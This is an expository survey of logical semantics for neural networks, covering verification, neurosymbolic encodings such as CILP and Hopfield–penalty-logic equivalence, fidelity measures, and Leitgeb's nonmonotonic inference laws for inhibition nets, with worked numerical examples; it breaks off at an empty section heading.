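# Logical semantics for neural networks and sound approximate reasoning about their outputs

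## What it means to give a neural network a semantics

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nothing in the weights indicates what they stand for. In logic, a semantics is the part of a theory that gives symbols their meanings and so determines which sentences are true. A logical semantics for a neural network connects the network's numbers to sentences that can be true or false, so that people can reason about the network using rules they have proved reliable. Most of the work comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic reasoning, and neural network verification, which adapts the methods computer scientists use to prove ordinary programs correct.

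### A question that testing cannot settle

Take a network with one input x, three units in the middle and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x − 0.333)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 0.334)
- h₃ = max(0, x − 0.335)
- y = 1000h₁ − 2000h₂ + 1000h₃

Suppose y must not exceed 0.5 for any x between 0 and 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets the output 0 all 101 times, but at x = 0.334 the output is 1. The output exceeds 0.5 only for inputs between 0.3335 and 0.3345, and a thousand inputs drawn at random would all miss that interval about 37% of the time. A reader can find the spike by inspecting four lines of arithmetic, but nobody can do the same with millions of weights. Testing on a finer grid would still leave gaps between the points.

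The units, called neurons, are arranged in an input layer, any number of hidden layers and an output layer. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The hidden neurons above use ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Applied in order, the layers form a single function from lists of input numbers to lists of output numbers. The state of a network is the list of all its neurons' values at one moment. For x = 0.334, the state here is (0.334, 0.001, 0, 0, 1).

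*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a common form for questions like the one about the threshold: for any input that meets some precondition, the output meets some postcondition. An input that breaks the rule is a counterexample. One example is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible action and taking the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing should be below 1500. This property covers only a small part of what anyone wants from such a system. A full definition of correct behaviour is usually out of reach (nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat), so verification checks partial properties. Albarghouthi holds that choosing these properties is harder than checking them.

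### Interpretations, models and entailment

A logical language consists of symbols and rules for building sentences from them. In propositional logic, the basic symbols are letters like A and B, which stand for whole statements, such as "the switch is closed" and "the lamp is lit". An interpretation assigns true or false to every letter, so two letters have four possible interpretations.

Now take a knowledge base, meaning a set of sentences, that contains A and A → B ("if A then B"). The second sentence is false only where A is true and B is false, so the only one of the four interpretations that makes both sentences true is the one where A and B are both true. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true, so this knowledge base has exactly one model. It therefore entails B, meaning that B is true in every model of it.

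Inference rules, such as "from A and A → B, write down B", supply the steps of reasoning that entailment itself does not involve. A set of rules is sound if it derives only sentences that are true in every model of the premises, and complete if it derives all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* entry describes soundness as not having too many deductions and completeness as having enough. The rule "from B and A → B, write down A" is unsound, because the lamp may be lit from another circuit while the switch is open. A system with no rules is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve.

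The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to verifiers, which are programs that take a network and a property and look for a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Inference rules are judged against every model of the premises, whereas a verifier is judged against the behaviour of one particular network. A verifier can therefore apply sound rules to a faulty description of the network and reach a false conclusion about the network itself.

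### Three things that go by the name

A good deal of confusion comes from the fact that "semantics of a neural network" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In neurosymbolic AI, giving a neural network a semantics usually means mapping its states to interpretations of a logical language. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) begins with a network of four neurons, A, B, h and C, each with the value 0 or 1. A and B feed h, h feeds C, and every connection has weight 1. A neuron takes the value 1 when its weighted input plus its bias is at least 0. The bias is 1 for A and −1 for the other three. If the network starts in the state (0, 1, 0, 1), in the order A, B, h, C, one update gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a second gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which further updates leave unchanged. Reading 1 as true and 0 as false, and ignoring the hidden neuron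 h, turns this final state into the interpretation in which A and C are true and B is false. That interpretation is a model of the knowledge base "A; if A then C; if B then C".

That knowledge base has a second model, in which B is also true, so it does not entail that B is false. The network still settles with B at 0 because, like a logic program, it computes the model with the fewest true letters. Even for a network this small, what it "represents" depends on how we choose to interpret it.

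Verification researchers more often mean a translation of the whole network into a formula. The formula's variables stand for the values of neurons, and an interpretation assigns a real number to each. Albarghouthi translates a ReLU neuron into two conditionals: if the input is above 0, the output equals the input; if it is 0 or below, the output is 0. Joining the formulas for all neurons and connections gives one formula, whose length grows in proportion to the size of the network. Its models correspond exactly to the network's possible runs, provided that every neuron computes a piecewise-linear function, one made of straight pieces. We can settle the threshold question by adding "x is between 0 and 1" and "y is greater than 0.5" to the formula for the small network and checking whether the result has a model. It has the model x = 0.334, h₁ = 0.001, h₂ = h₃ = 0, y = 1. If it had no model,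 the property would hold for every one of the infinitely many inputs. This check is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

An exact formula of this kind does not specify what any neuron represents. It relates h₁ to x and y in the same way whether x is a temperature or the brightness of a pixel.

In its third use, "semantics" means what it means for any programming language, a mathematical account of the function that a program computes. Neural networks largely lack such an account. Developers commonly store and exchange trained networks in a file format called ONNX, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing one for part of the format since 2024 and has announced no release date. The paper's own standard, a language for putting questions to verifiers,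 works around the missing semantics by listing the minimum that any network format must define, such as which numbers a type contains and which function a stored network represents.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides such an account in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and gives each operation a mathematical meaning, so the whole graph denotes a function. The same graph can denote different functions depending on whether its values are exact real numbers, 32-bit machine numbers, or intervals that enclose a range of values.

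The difference shows up even in the small network. Over the real numbers, y reaches exactly 1 at x = 0.334. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 0.333 or 0.334 exactly, and the highest output it can give for inputs from 0 to 1 is about 0.999987. Whether y ever reaches 1 therefore depends on the semantics. Roy and colleagues point out that verifiers often treat networks as real-valued although the networks run in finite precision. George and colleagues describe more mundane mismatches, such as an export step that changes the graph, or a certificate of good behaviour that is based on the wrong convention for padding an image. In such cases the proof may be correct but apply to a different program from the one that runs.

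### Four meanings of "approximate"

Exact answers are expensive, so most practical methods approximate. The word covers four different things, and the threshold question can illustrate most of them.

Approximate reasoning can mean computing a guaranteed bound. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 0.667 and h₃ at most 0.665, while h₂ is at least 0, so y is at most 667 + 665 = 1332. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful for a threshold of 0.5. Albarghouthi uses "approximate verification" for sharper versions of this method, which compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps others.

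A semantics for a neural network can use degrees of truth. In the fuzzy logic that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use as an example, a sentence has a truth value from 0 to 1, "not" subtracts the value from 1, and "or" takes the larger of two values. Suppose A has a value of at most 0.1, and "A or B" has a value between 0.4 and 0.5. Then B must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, because A is too low to be the larger value. This inference is as strict as any in classical logic, even though the truth values are graded.

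Probability is a third meaning. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then y exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.001, and that figure can be exact. The literature also calls some methods probably sound, meaning that their answers are only rarely wrong. A probability is not a degree of truth, even when the two numbers are equal. In the fuzzy logic above, joining two sentences of value 0.5 with "or" always gives 0.5, but if two events each have probability 0.5, the probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

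The last kind is an estimate without a guarantee, which an analyst deduces from the weights under a simplifying assumption. For instance, if we assume that h₁, h₂ and h₃ vary independently, we estimate that y is above 0.5 for about 52% of inputs, when the true share is 0.1%. The assumption fails badly because all three neurons receive the same x, and an analyst who notices this will revise the estimate. Better assumptions improve the estimate but don't provide a bound.

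### Nets as logic, and the case against

Neural networks have been described in logic since they were first proposed. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated the firing of each cell at a given time as a proposition. Their idealised neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and no inhibitory input did. They proved that every net without loops has a description in propositional logic with time steps added, and that every expression of that kind describes some such net, provided (roughly) that the expression is false when all its parts are false.

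They worked through a known illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They built the wiring from these two sentences.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that neither of them took the formal equivalence to be "a factual explanation", and they noted that indefinitely many different nets realise any one expression. Their proof also assumes that neurons are all-or-none. Today's networks compute with graded values, so the correspondence needs a new argument for them.

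Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, doubted that a neural network could be given an exact semantics at the level of the concepts people care about. On this account, a concept such as "coffee cup" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The equations for single units are exact, but laws stated in terms of concepts will in general be incomplete, informal or imprecise. These laws relate to the unit-level equations roughly as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics.

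The main illustration is a network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, it always finds the right answer, as if it had Ohm's law stored inside it. Given contradictory data, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit's constraints as possible, violating Ohm's law where necessary. By contrast, a classical knowledge base that contains a contradiction entails every sentence.

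This is thin evidence for a general thesis. The designers had built the circuit knowledge into the network by hand, and Smolensky aimed to formulate the hypothesis, expressly declining to argue its scientific merit. The thesis casts doubt only on an exact logic of the concepts that people use to describe a task. It is compatible with an exact formula whose variables stand for single neurons, like Albarghouthi's.

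### Six views and four disputes

Later work has gone in six main directions.

- One school maps the states of a network to interpretations, and credits the network with a knowledge base when the states it settles into are models of that knowledge base.
- Another reads the spread of activation as default inference, the kind that yields "if A, then normally B" and gives way to further information.
- A third line of work matches ReLU networks, under conditions on their weights, with formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1.
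- Designers of differentiable logics turn the degree of truth of a sentence into a quantity that training can push upwards.
- Many verification researchers leave meanings aside and compute sound bounds on everything a network can output.
- The most recent approach starts from an explanation of how a particular network works inside, and builds from it either a proof or a heuristic estimate.

These views differ on four questions. The first is which interpretations of a network's activations count as its semantics. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that without a principled way of choosing an interpretation, every network represents every possible body of knowledge. The second is how much precision a bound must give up to stay sound on a network of useful size. The third is whether theorems about real numbers still hold for the finite-precision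 machines on which networks run. The fourth is whether approximate truth survives logical inference, or whether a chain of valid steps can lead from nearly true premises to a plainly false conclusion.

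## Reading network states as interpretations of a logic

Over the past three decades, researchers have used seemingly unrelated methods to put logic into neural networks. Some set the weights so that the network carries out a logic program step by step. Others match a network's energy function to a list of weighted sentences, or train the network with a penalty for breaking rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez argue that these methods share one structure and offer a single definition that covers them. If they are right, a proof about the definition applies to many methods at once, and researchers can see where two methods differ by comparing their parts.

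### Three parts and three definitions

The first part is an encoding map, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. A single interpretation wouldn't be enough, because a network with neurons only for A and B leaves the truth of C open. The second part is the set of stable states. In a network with finitely many states, these are the states that some run returns to infinitely often, so a network that cycles also has stable states. The last part is an aggregation function, which combines the sets of interpretations from all the stable states into one. In every example in the paper, this function is either union or intersection.

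Write M(N) for the combined set of a network N, and M(L) for the set of models of a knowledge base L. The definitions are then:

- N is a neural model of L if M(N) is not empty and every interpretation in it is a model of L. (The network is not itself a model in the logician's sense.)
- N is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, M(N) settles every question of entailment: L entails another knowledge base K exactly when every interpretation in M(N) is a model of K.
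- A class of networks and a logic are semantically equivalent if every knowledge base of the logic has a semantic encoding in the class, and every network in the class is a semantic encoding of some knowledge base.

The usual way to prove that a network is a semantic encoding is to show that M(N) and M(L) are the same set. The definition does not require this, because it is impossible for some knowledge bases in first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations. A first-order knowledge base with an infinite model also has models of every larger infinite size, and these are too many to form a set.

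Their simplest example has two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other, and takes the value 1 when its input is at least 0. From (0, 0), each neuron receives 2, so the next state is (1, 1). From (1, 1), each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the next state is (0, 0). From (1, 0), A receives 1 and B receives 0.5, so the next state is (1, 1). By symmetry, (0, 1) also leads to (1, 1). Every run therefore eventually alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

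If 1 means true, (0, 0) stands for the interpretations in which A and B are both false, and (1, 1) for those in which both are true. Their union is the set of interpretations in which A and B have the same truth value. These are exactly the models of "A if and only if B", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence even though it never reaches a stable state. Their intersection is empty, since no interpretation makes A both true and false, so under intersection the network encodes a contradiction. The weights are the same in both cases, so what the network encodes also depends on the aggregation function.

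The four-neuron network from the introduction meets only one of the first two definitions. Its one interpretation (A and C true, B false) is a model of "A; if A then C; if B then C", so the network is a neural model of that knowledge base. It is not a semantic encoding, because the interpretation also makes "not B" true, which the three sentences do not entail.

### Logic programs that run as networks

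If we read the same three sentences as a logic program, the same network encodes them exactly. A logic program consists of rules such as C ← A ("C if A") and facts such as A. Its meaning comes from an operator, T, that turns one interpretation into another. A letter is true in the new interpretation exactly when it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were all true in the old one. A fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so it is always true in the new interpretation. The models of the program are the fixed points of T, the interpretations that T leaves unchanged.

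Take the program C ← A, C ← B, A, and start with every letter false. Applying T once makes A true, because A is a fact. Applying it again makes C true, because A now is. A third application changes nothing. B stays false throughout, since no rule concludes it. In the network, the signal from A to C has to pass through the hidden neuron h, so one application of T takes two updates:

| Applications of T | Letters that are true | Updates of the network | State (A, B, h, C) |
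|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | A | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | A, C | 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | A, C | 6 | (1, 0, 1, 1) |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that this kind of agreement makes the network a semantic encoding of the program under union, provided that every model of the program has a state that represents it and that both T and the network always reach a fixed point. Agreement here means that updating the network and then reading it gives the same interpretation as reading it and then applying T. If a state represents a model, T does not change that model, so updating the network until it settles does not change the interpretation. The resulting stable state therefore represents the same model. Conversely, T cannot change the interpretation of a stable state, so that interpretation is a model.

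The theorem covers a family of constructions that began with Hölldobler and Kalinke in 1994. The best known is CILP, the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming system, which d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha published in 1999. CILP gives each rule a hidden neuron and feeds the output neurons back into the input neurons so that the network can apply T repeatedly. Its neurons take graded values between −1 and 1, which lets a standard training procedure adjust the weights after the network is built. A value above a chosen threshold counts as true, one below the negative of that threshold counts as false, and anything in between counts as unknown.

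Requiring T to reach a fixed point excludes some programs. For the one-rule program A ← not A, T flips the truth value of A at every step, so it never reaches a fixed point. T always reaches one if the program has no circular rules.

Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, works in the opposite direction, from network to program. For any network of on/off neurons, Antić writes one rule per neuron, listing its input neurons and their weights, and proves that the resulting program has the same operator as the network. This result is less informative than it sounds, because each rule makes its neuron true when a weighted sum reaches a threshold, so the program is the wiring diagram in another notation. It becomes an ordinary logic program if every weight is 1 and every threshold equals the neuron's number of inputs. Antić also assumes that a neuron stays active once activated.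 Under that assumption, the two-neuron network would stop at (1, 1) and no longer encode "A if and only if B".

### From letters to objects

So far every letter has had its own neuron, a scheme Odense and d'Avila Garcez call "neurons as atoms". An atom is the smallest kind of sentence that can be true or false. Under this scheme, a knowledge base that mentions a thousand atoms needs a thousand neurons. First-order logic forms its atoms by applying predicates, such as "is a cat", to objects, so when there are infinitely many objects, no network has enough neurons.

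The alternative is to use distributed atoms, where some neurons hold the arguments of a predicate, meaning the objects it applies to, and another neuron holds the predicate's truth value for those arguments. One example has four objects, a, b, c and d, and two predicates, R₁ and R₂. Two input neurons pick out the object, with (1, 1) for a, (1, 0) for b, (0, 1) for c and (0, 0) for d. Two output neurons give the truth values of R₁ and R₂ for that object, and both are 1 when at least one input is 1.

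This language has eight atoms and so 256 interpretations. The stable state (1, 0, 1, 1) fixes only R₁(b) and R₂(b), which leaves 64 interpretations. Intersecting the sets for all four objects leaves one, in which both predicates are true of a, b and c and false of d. That is the only model of the knowledge base "R₁ and R₂ hold of the same objects; R₁ holds of a, b and c; R₁ does not hold of d". Union would fail here, because 63 of the 64 interpretations for any single object are wrong about at least one of the others. The authors use union when each stable state represents models of the whole knowledge base, and intersection when each state supplies only part of the information.

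Distributed atoms also allow a labelled dataset to be treated as a knowledge base. Each label becomes a predicate, each input gets a name, and each training example becomes a sentence, such as "Cat(image 17)". A network that labels images then determines one interpretation, the intersection over all possible images, and training searches for an interpretation that makes the training sentences true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense conclude that ordinary deep learning is already a way of encoding a knowledge base.

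They also point out that the logic contributes little at this stage. The training sentences entail nothing about new images, so logic gives no reason to prefer one model of those sentences to another. Networks generalise because they tend to give similar inputs similar labels, and that notion of similarity comes from outside the logic.

A smaller gap is that the training sentences record only which labels apply, so a network that gives every label to every image satisfies all of them. Excluding that network requires more sentences in the knowledge base, such as a rule that no image has two labels.

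### Strong, soft and hard encodings

Many classifiers satisfy the one-label rule by design. Their last layer applies softmax, which turns the output values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label with the largest number becomes the answer. Ties aside, exactly one label is true of each input, whatever the weights are. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this a hard encoding, because the architecture guarantees that the network satisfies the knowledge base. Strictly, the guarantee comes from picking the largest number, since no label is fully true if we read softmax values such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as degrees of truth.

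Their other example, the convolutional networks common in image recognition, is weaker. Designers build these networks so that shifting a cat across a picture should not change the answer "cat", but in practice most of them satisfy that sentence only approximately.

In a strong encoding, the designer chooses the weights so that the network provably encodes the knowledge base, as in CILP. The proof applies to the network before training, and training on data can then erase the knowledge.

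A soft encoding puts the knowledge into the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, often by giving sentences degrees of truth. The network starts out far from satisfying the knowledge base and gets closer as it trains. When the data contradict the rules, the trained network can be a compromise between the two. The danger is a "reasoning shortcut", where the network satisfies the rules by giving their concepts an unintended meaning.

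In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, the preprint of their later paper, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) suggest that the choice between setting weights and shaping the loss depends on how much the designer trusts the background knowledge. A strong encoding makes sense if contradictions in the data are likely to be minor, and a soft one if much of what the network needs to learn is missing from the rules or conflicts with them.

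### Hopfield networks and penalty logic

An equivalence is a stronger claim because it covers a whole class of networks, whatever their weights. The classic case is the Hopfield network. Its neurons are on or off and update one at a time, connections between two neurons have the same weight in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. Each state has an energy, a number that updates never increase, so the network settles at a local minimum, a state where changing any single neuron would not lower the energy.

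Penalty logic assigns a penalty to each sentence. The penalty of an interpretation is the sum of the penalties of the sentences it makes false, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest penalty. A contradictory knowledge base therefore still has models. Given "A" with penalty 3 and "not A" with penalty 1, the model makes A true and has a penalty of 1.

Pinkas proved in 1995 that every Hopfield network has a penalty-logic knowledge base that ranks interpretations exactly as the network's energy ranks states. Conversely, every such knowledge base has a matching network, which may need hidden neurons.

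For example, if the penalty is 1 when "A" is false and 2 when "A if and only if B" is false, the total penalty is 1 + A + 2B − 4AB, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The corresponding network has a weight of 4 between its two neurons and biases of −1 for A and −2 for B.

| State (A, B) | Penalty | Does the network rest here? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 2 | no |
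| (0, 1) | 3 | no |

The knowledge base's only model is (1, 1). At (0, 0), A receives −1 and B receives −2, so neither turns on and the network stays there. From (1, 0), the network can settle in either (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on which neuron updates first. The union over the resting states therefore includes an interpretation that is not a model, so the network is not even a neural model of the knowledge base, although its energy reproduces the knowledge base's penalties.

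Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore prove only that a Hopfield network is a semantic encoding of a penalty-logic knowledge base if it always reaches the lowest possible energy. They say that local minima prevent them from using Pinkas's theorem to prove semantic equivalence for the whole class. Simulated annealing, which adds randomness and slowly reduces it, can guarantee the lowest energy in a randomised version of the network, but it takes too long in practice. The later paper by d'Avila Garcez and Odense nevertheless lists Hopfield networks and penalty logic as equivalent. This equivalence holds for the energy and penalty functions, but it does not extend to the states where a network stops.

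### Measuring a near miss

Soft encodings rarely satisfy a knowledge base completely, so their designers need to measure how close an encoding comes. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call such a measure a fidelity measure if it ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the knowledge base.

One common measure of fidelity is the probability that the knowledge base is true. Suppose a network has three outputs, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which we read as independent probabilities that Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are true. The knowledge base "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃" then has fidelity 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. Semantic loss trains a network to reduce the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the same as raising the fidelity.

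The fidelity depends on how the outputs are interpreted. If they are degrees of truth, and "and" takes the smallest value, the same network has a fidelity of 0.4. For an example where exactly one of two outputs should be true, the paper reports a fidelity of 0.37, but that is the probability of breaking the rule, so the fidelity should be 0.63.

A third proposal conflicts with the definition. It compares M(N) with M(L) by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any interpretation in either set to the other set. The fidelity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance.

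We can apply this to the four-neuron network, reading its knowledge base as ordinary sentences. M(N) contains one interpretation, in which A and C are true and B is false. M(L) contains that interpretation and a second, in which all three letters are true. If we measure distance by the share of letters on which two interpretations differ, the second model is 1/3 away from M(N), and the fidelity is 2/3. But the network is a neural model of the knowledge base, so the definition requires a fidelity of 1.

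The same thing happens whenever the network's interpretations are a proper subset of a finite set of models. The Hausdorff distance penalises a network for leaving out models, even though the definition of a neural model allows it to omit some. One could fix this by measuring only how far the interpretations in M(N) lie from M(L). Alternatively, one could keep the Hausdorff distance as a measure of how far the network is from having exactly the models of the knowledge base.

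### Coverage, and a first use

Odense and d'Avila Garcez set two tests for their framework: it must capture enough of the methods that people use, and it must produce insight into them. The evidence on coverage is good. Their preprint sorts five families by the same few choices:

| Family | Encoding map | Aggregation | How the logic gets into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-program networks such as CILP | neurons as atoms | union | the designer sets the weights |
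| Penalty logic | neurons as atoms | union | by equivalence |
| Graph neural networks | a map of their own | union | the designer sets the weights |
| Fuzzy training losses | distributed atoms | intersection | training raises a fuzzy fidelity |
| Semantic loss | neurons as atoms | union | training raises a probability |

Another theorem extends the framework to results that match transformers, the networks behind language models, with a logic. The framework does not cover networks with chaotic behaviour or methods that map states directly to sentences without using interpretations. Its coverage also depends on restricting the encoding map, because with an arbitrary map any network could encode anything.

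There is less evidence of insight. The main attempt to provide it is d'Avila Garcez and Odense's analysis of when background knowledge helps a network learn. They assume finitely many possible inputs, and they assume that training, if it goes on long enough, always reaches a model of the knowledge base. Training starts from random weights, so it reaches each model with some probability. Only one model labels every input correctly.

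Let p be the probability that training on the data alone ends at the correct model, and q the probability that it ends at some model in which the background knowledge is true. The paper's first condition is that adding true background knowledge removes the models that violate it and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. The probability of reaching the correct model then rises from p to p/q. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, it doubles to 0.2. If the knowledge already holds in every model where training could have ended, q is 1 and adding the knowledge makes no difference.

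Their second condition is a bias towards simplicity. The probability of a model must depend only on the length of the shortest knowledge base that singles it out, and models with shorter ones must be more likely. This implies the first condition. It also means that background knowledge is most useful when it eliminates simple wrong answers. For example, "every image has every label" is a very short description, so training is likely to reach this wrong answer unless a rule against double labels removes it.

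Both conditions are assumptions about the learning algorithm, and the paper reports no experiment that tests them. It acknowledges that extra knowledge can change the loss unpredictably and make the correct model harder to reach. It also doubts that what is simple for a network is simple in logic, since a network tends to give neighbouring inputs the same label even where the shortest logical description would separate them.

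## Laws of default inference that networks obey

The methods described so far find a network's meaning in the states where it settles. A second line of work looks at how the network reaches those states. If switching on the neurons for "bird" switches on the neurons for "can fly", the network has in effect passed from a premise to a conclusion, and we can ask what laws such steps obey. The laws must allow a new premise to remove an old conclusion, which classical logic does not. For example, people who hear that something is a bird expect it to fly, but they drop the expectation when they hear that it is a penguin. Logicians call such default inference nonmonotonic.

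The idea goes back to Balkenius and Gärdenfors. Their *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991) defines an inference relation between a network's input and the state it settles into, and shows that this relation satisfies some of the basic postulates of nonmonotonic logic. Blutner explains two of their techniques in *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory*. They order states by information, so that one state carries at least as much information as another if every neuron is at least as active in the first as in the second. They also "clamp" the input, holding its neurons on while the others update, so that a conclusion always contains its premise.

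### Birds, penguins and a blocked connection

Leitgeb proved exact theorems a decade later, in a 2001 paper and in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (2003). An inhibition net has on/off neurons and unweighted connections. Excitatory connections run from one neuron to another. Inhibitory connections run from a neuron to an excitatory connection, which they block. At each step, a neuron is on if the input holds it on or an active neuron excites it through an unblocked connection. One extra neuron, the bias, is always on. If the net has no cycles, each input leads to exactly one stable state, whatever state the net starts in.

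In Leitgeb's example, n₁ excites n₂ and n₃, and n₄ blocks the connection from n₁ to n₂. Each sentence has a pattern, which is a set of neurons. If we leave out the bias, the pattern is {n₁} for "bird", {n₁, n₂} for "flies", {n₁, n₃} for "has wings" and {n₁, n₄} for "penguin". The pattern for "A and B" is the union of the two patterns, because a large red object activates both the detectors for large things and those for red things. The pattern for "not A" contains all the neurons outside A's pattern.

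The conditional "A normally implies B", written A ⇒ B, is true in the net if the stable state reached from A's pattern contains B's pattern.

| Premise | Neurons held on | Stable state | Some conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | n₁ | n₁, n₂, n₃ | flies, has wings |
| bird and penguin | n₁, n₄ | n₁, n₃, n₄ | does not fly, has wings |

Adding "penguin" removes "flies" because n₄ blocks the only connection that leads to n₂. The conclusion about wings remains because nothing blocks n₃. Without inhibitory connections, more input could only produce more activity, so the network would never withdraw a default conclusion.

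A logic program can reproduce this behaviour with the rule "flies if bird and not penguin", and Leitgeb proves that acyclic inhibition nets and logic programs without circular rules can simulate each other. (Antić treats negative weights in networks of on/off neurons in a related way, using answer sets, a standard semantics for logic programs with "not".) Each letter of the program is a node and each rule can be read on its own, whereas in the net a sentence is a pattern over several neurons and a single connection need not mean anything. The laws are still exact in these simple nets, although Smolensky expected concepts spread over many units to obey only imprecise ones.

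### The rules of system CL

In 1990, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor described a family of systems for default reasoning. CL ("cumulative with loop") is the one that fits acyclic nets. Below, → is the ordinary "if", which allows no exceptions.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A | A normally implies itself. |
| Left Equivalence | from A ↔ B and A ⇒ C, infer B ⇒ C | Equivalent premises have the same normal consequences. |
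| Right Weakening | from A → B and C ⇒ A, infer C ⇒ B | Whatever follows strictly from a normal consequence is a normal consequence. |
| Cautious Cut | from A ∧ B ⇒ C and A ⇒ B, infer A ⇒ C | A premise that was to be expected anyway can be dropped. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | from A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, infer A ∧ B ⇒ C | Learning something expected removes no conclusion. |
| Loop | from A₀ ⇒ A₁, A₁ ⇒ A₂, …, Aⱼ ⇒ A₀, infer Aᵣ ⇒ Aₛ for any r and s | If defaults run in a circle, each sentence in it normally implies all the others. |

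The list does not include plain chaining. In the example net, penguins are normally birds and birds normally fly, but penguins do not normally fly.

To see why Cautious Monotonicity holds, suppose the net settles into state S from input A, and we then also keep switched on some neurons that are already on in S. This changes nothing in S, so S is still stable. Each input has only one stable state, so the net settles into S again.

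Loop permits chaining when the chain closes on itself, as in A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C and C ⇒ A. When the neurons are arranged in layers so that every connection leads upwards, a neuron in the bottom layer is on only if the input holds it on. Within that layer, B's pattern must therefore lie inside A's, C's inside B's and A's inside C's, so all three are the same. The three stable states then agree on the bottom layer and excite the same neurons in the next, where the same argument applies.

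Feedback can break the Loop rule. One example has three neurons with connections a→b, b→c and c→a, where a blocks b→c, b blocks c→a, and c blocks a→b. Holding a on switches b on and keeps c off. By symmetry, b leads to c and c leads to a. These defaults form a circle, yet a does not lead to c. Leitgeb proves separately that for nets with feedback in which every sentence still leads to a single stable state, the exact laws are CL without Loop. The three-neuron net fails that condition, because with no input its activity can circulate forever.

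Leitgeb proved that CL is sound and complete for acyclic nets. The conditionals true in such a net are always closed under the six rules, and for every consistent set of conditionals closed under the rules, there is a net in which exactly those conditionals are true. Any law that all such nets obey therefore follows from the six rules. A designer can also write down any list of defaults and know that some net satisfies it, unless the rules derive a contradiction from no premise at all.

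Leitgeb's completeness proofs construct the net from situations ordered by how normal they are, with one neuron for each situation. The pattern for a sentence activates the neurons for the situations in which it is false, so the situations with inactive neurons are the ones that remain. Suppose there are two situations, a flying bird that is not a penguin (s₁) and a flightless penguin (s₂), and the first is more normal. The bias excites s₂ through a connection that s₁ blocks when active. The input "bird" is true in both situations, so it activates neither neuron. The bias then activates s₂, which rules out the penguin and leaves the flying bird. The input "penguin" is false in s₁, so it activates s₁, which blocks the bias from activating s₂ and leaves the penguin.

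This construction produces very large nets, since twenty letters already allow about a million combinations of truth values. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that training would find such a net.

The same method covers related systems. System P adds the rule that if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then "A or B" ⇒ C. It is sound and complete for acyclic nets in which "or" corresponds to the intersection of patterns and extra input can only switch other meaningful neurons off. Leitgeb admits that these conditions are less well motivated than the others, and imposes them mainly to obtain the theorem.

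Blutner extends the approach to Hopfield networks, where activations range from −1 to 1 and 0 means "no information". One example has three units, with weights of 0.2 between units 1 and 2, 0.1 between units 1 and 3, and −1 between units 2 and 3. If we clamp unit 1 at 1, the state of lowest energy is (1, 1, −1), so unit 1 normally implies unit 2. If we also clamp unit 3 at 1, the state of lowest energy becomes (1, −1, 1), and the conclusion no longer follows. As with penalty logic, this reading requires the network to reach its lowest energy.

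### Laws for a network that learns

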